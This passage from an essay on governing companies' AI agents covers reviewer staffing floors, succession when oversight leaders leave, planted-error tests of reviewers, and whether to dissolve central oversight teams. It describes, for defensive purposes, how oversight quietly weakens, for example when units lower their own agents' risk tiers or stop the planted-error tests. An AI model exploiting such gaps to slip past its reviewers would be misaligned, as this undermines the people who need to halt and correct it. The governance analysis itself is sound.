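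A staffing floor should depend on how much review work each tier creates. At this company, the 40 high-stakes agents need 25 reviewers on duty. If only 20 are available, the company could run only 32 of those agents under the floor, and the business units would have to decide which eight to pause. If a shortage of reviewers doesn't force the company to pause agents, the floor is only a target, like OpenAI's undefined 20%.

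Hospital staffing rules show that a required minimum can secure staff without clearly improving results. After California set minimum nurse staffing levels in 2004, hospitals employed more nurses, but Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2012) found no improvement in patient safety. After a similar rule in Queensland, however, McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) found a more favourable trend in deaths at the hospitals it covered than at others.

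### If both founders leave within a month

A company can test its oversight arrangements by imagining that the two people who built them resign. Suppose the company with 340 agents loses its head of oversight and the analyst who designed its risk tiers and planted-error tests. The second column shows who would make each decision if those two had relied on their own reputations, and the third shows who would make it if they had left a written mandate and trained deputies.

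| Decision | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Release or reject a held payment | The reviewer on duty | The reviewer on duty |
| Halt an agent | Staff who know they may | Anyone on the stop list |
| Restart a halted agent | Nobody, or the team that wants it back | Deputy head of oversight |
| Approve a new high-stakes agent | Nobody, so the launch waits | Deputy head, with the head of risk |
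| Change an agent's risk tier | The business unit, in practice | Deputy head |
| Raise a payment cap | An engineer, if somebody asks | Deputy head, after reading why it exists |
| Run the planted-error tests | Nobody | A second analyst who has run them before |
| Take a dispute to the board | Nobody the directors know | Deputy head, who already attends twice a year |
| Set the number of reviewers | The finance director | Management, at or above the staffing floor |

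If the company hasn't prepared, the right people still make only the first two decisions. A halted agent or a delayed launch soon brings complaints, so the company will probably find someone to deal with them. The decisions that pass to the wrong person unnoticed are more dangerous. Nobody complains when a business unit moves its own agent to a lower tier or when the planted errors stop, and the approval records look the same as before.

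The third column shows only who has the authority. To test whether the deputy can use it well, the founders could give her ten difficult past cases without the outcomes and compare her decisions and reasons with theirs. Some disagreement is healthy, because the founders may have been wrong. But if she would have lifted the nightly cap, she doesn't yet know enough about the agent.

The company can also run the test in practice by sending both founders on holiday for the same two weeks, with their phones off, and recording every decision that waited for them and every decision that someone made without the authority to do so. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost both its leaders in 2024, and the company dissolved it within days. A research team without its leaders is easier to disperse than a team that has to release payments every morning, but payment reviewers can keep working for months while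 nobody maintains the rules they follow.

### When dissolving the team is the right choice

Some oversight teams should be disbanded, because a central team may see agents too late and can give everyone else an excuse to stop thinking about risk. Similarly, many factories found that inspecting finished goods caught defects late, so they made line workers responsible for catching them earlier. By that argument, Meta was right to want its specialists near its products, and Microsoft had a case for moving people into product teams.

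Companies give the same explanation whether they are integrating oversight or abandoning it, so the announcement doesn't show which is happening. A better test is to list the team's duties before the change and check for each one six months later. Integration has worked if every duty has a named person with hours set aside for it, and if those people can still block a launch without the agreement of the manager who wants it. Someone should also be able to see problems that cross departments, such as a faulty agent that five units have copied.

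Reviewers should also keep catching about as many errors as they did before the change. Suppose they caught 15 of 20 planted errors before the company dispersed them. If they catch 14 of 20 six months later, the difference is well within chance and the change has probably done little harm. If they catch seven, the company has lost some of its ability to find errors, even if all the reviewers still work there and their new managers are pleased with them. The number of launches they restrict is a less reliable sign, because embedded reviewers may solve problems early and so need to restrict fewer launches.

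Integration suits routine checks that people in the department understand and can do as part of their jobs. It is a poor fit for deciding tiers, granting exceptions or testing the reviewers, because the department benefits from leniency. The manufacturer could let accounts payable take over all reviews of its invoice agent and keep two people outside the department to plant the errors and approve changes to the limits.

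None of the technology companies has published this kind of comparison. Microsoft and Meta described where people went, and OpenAI named who its research leaders report to, but those facts are compatible with either outcome. A company that wants to find out needs to test its reviewers before it dissolves the team, because it can't collect a baseline afterwards.
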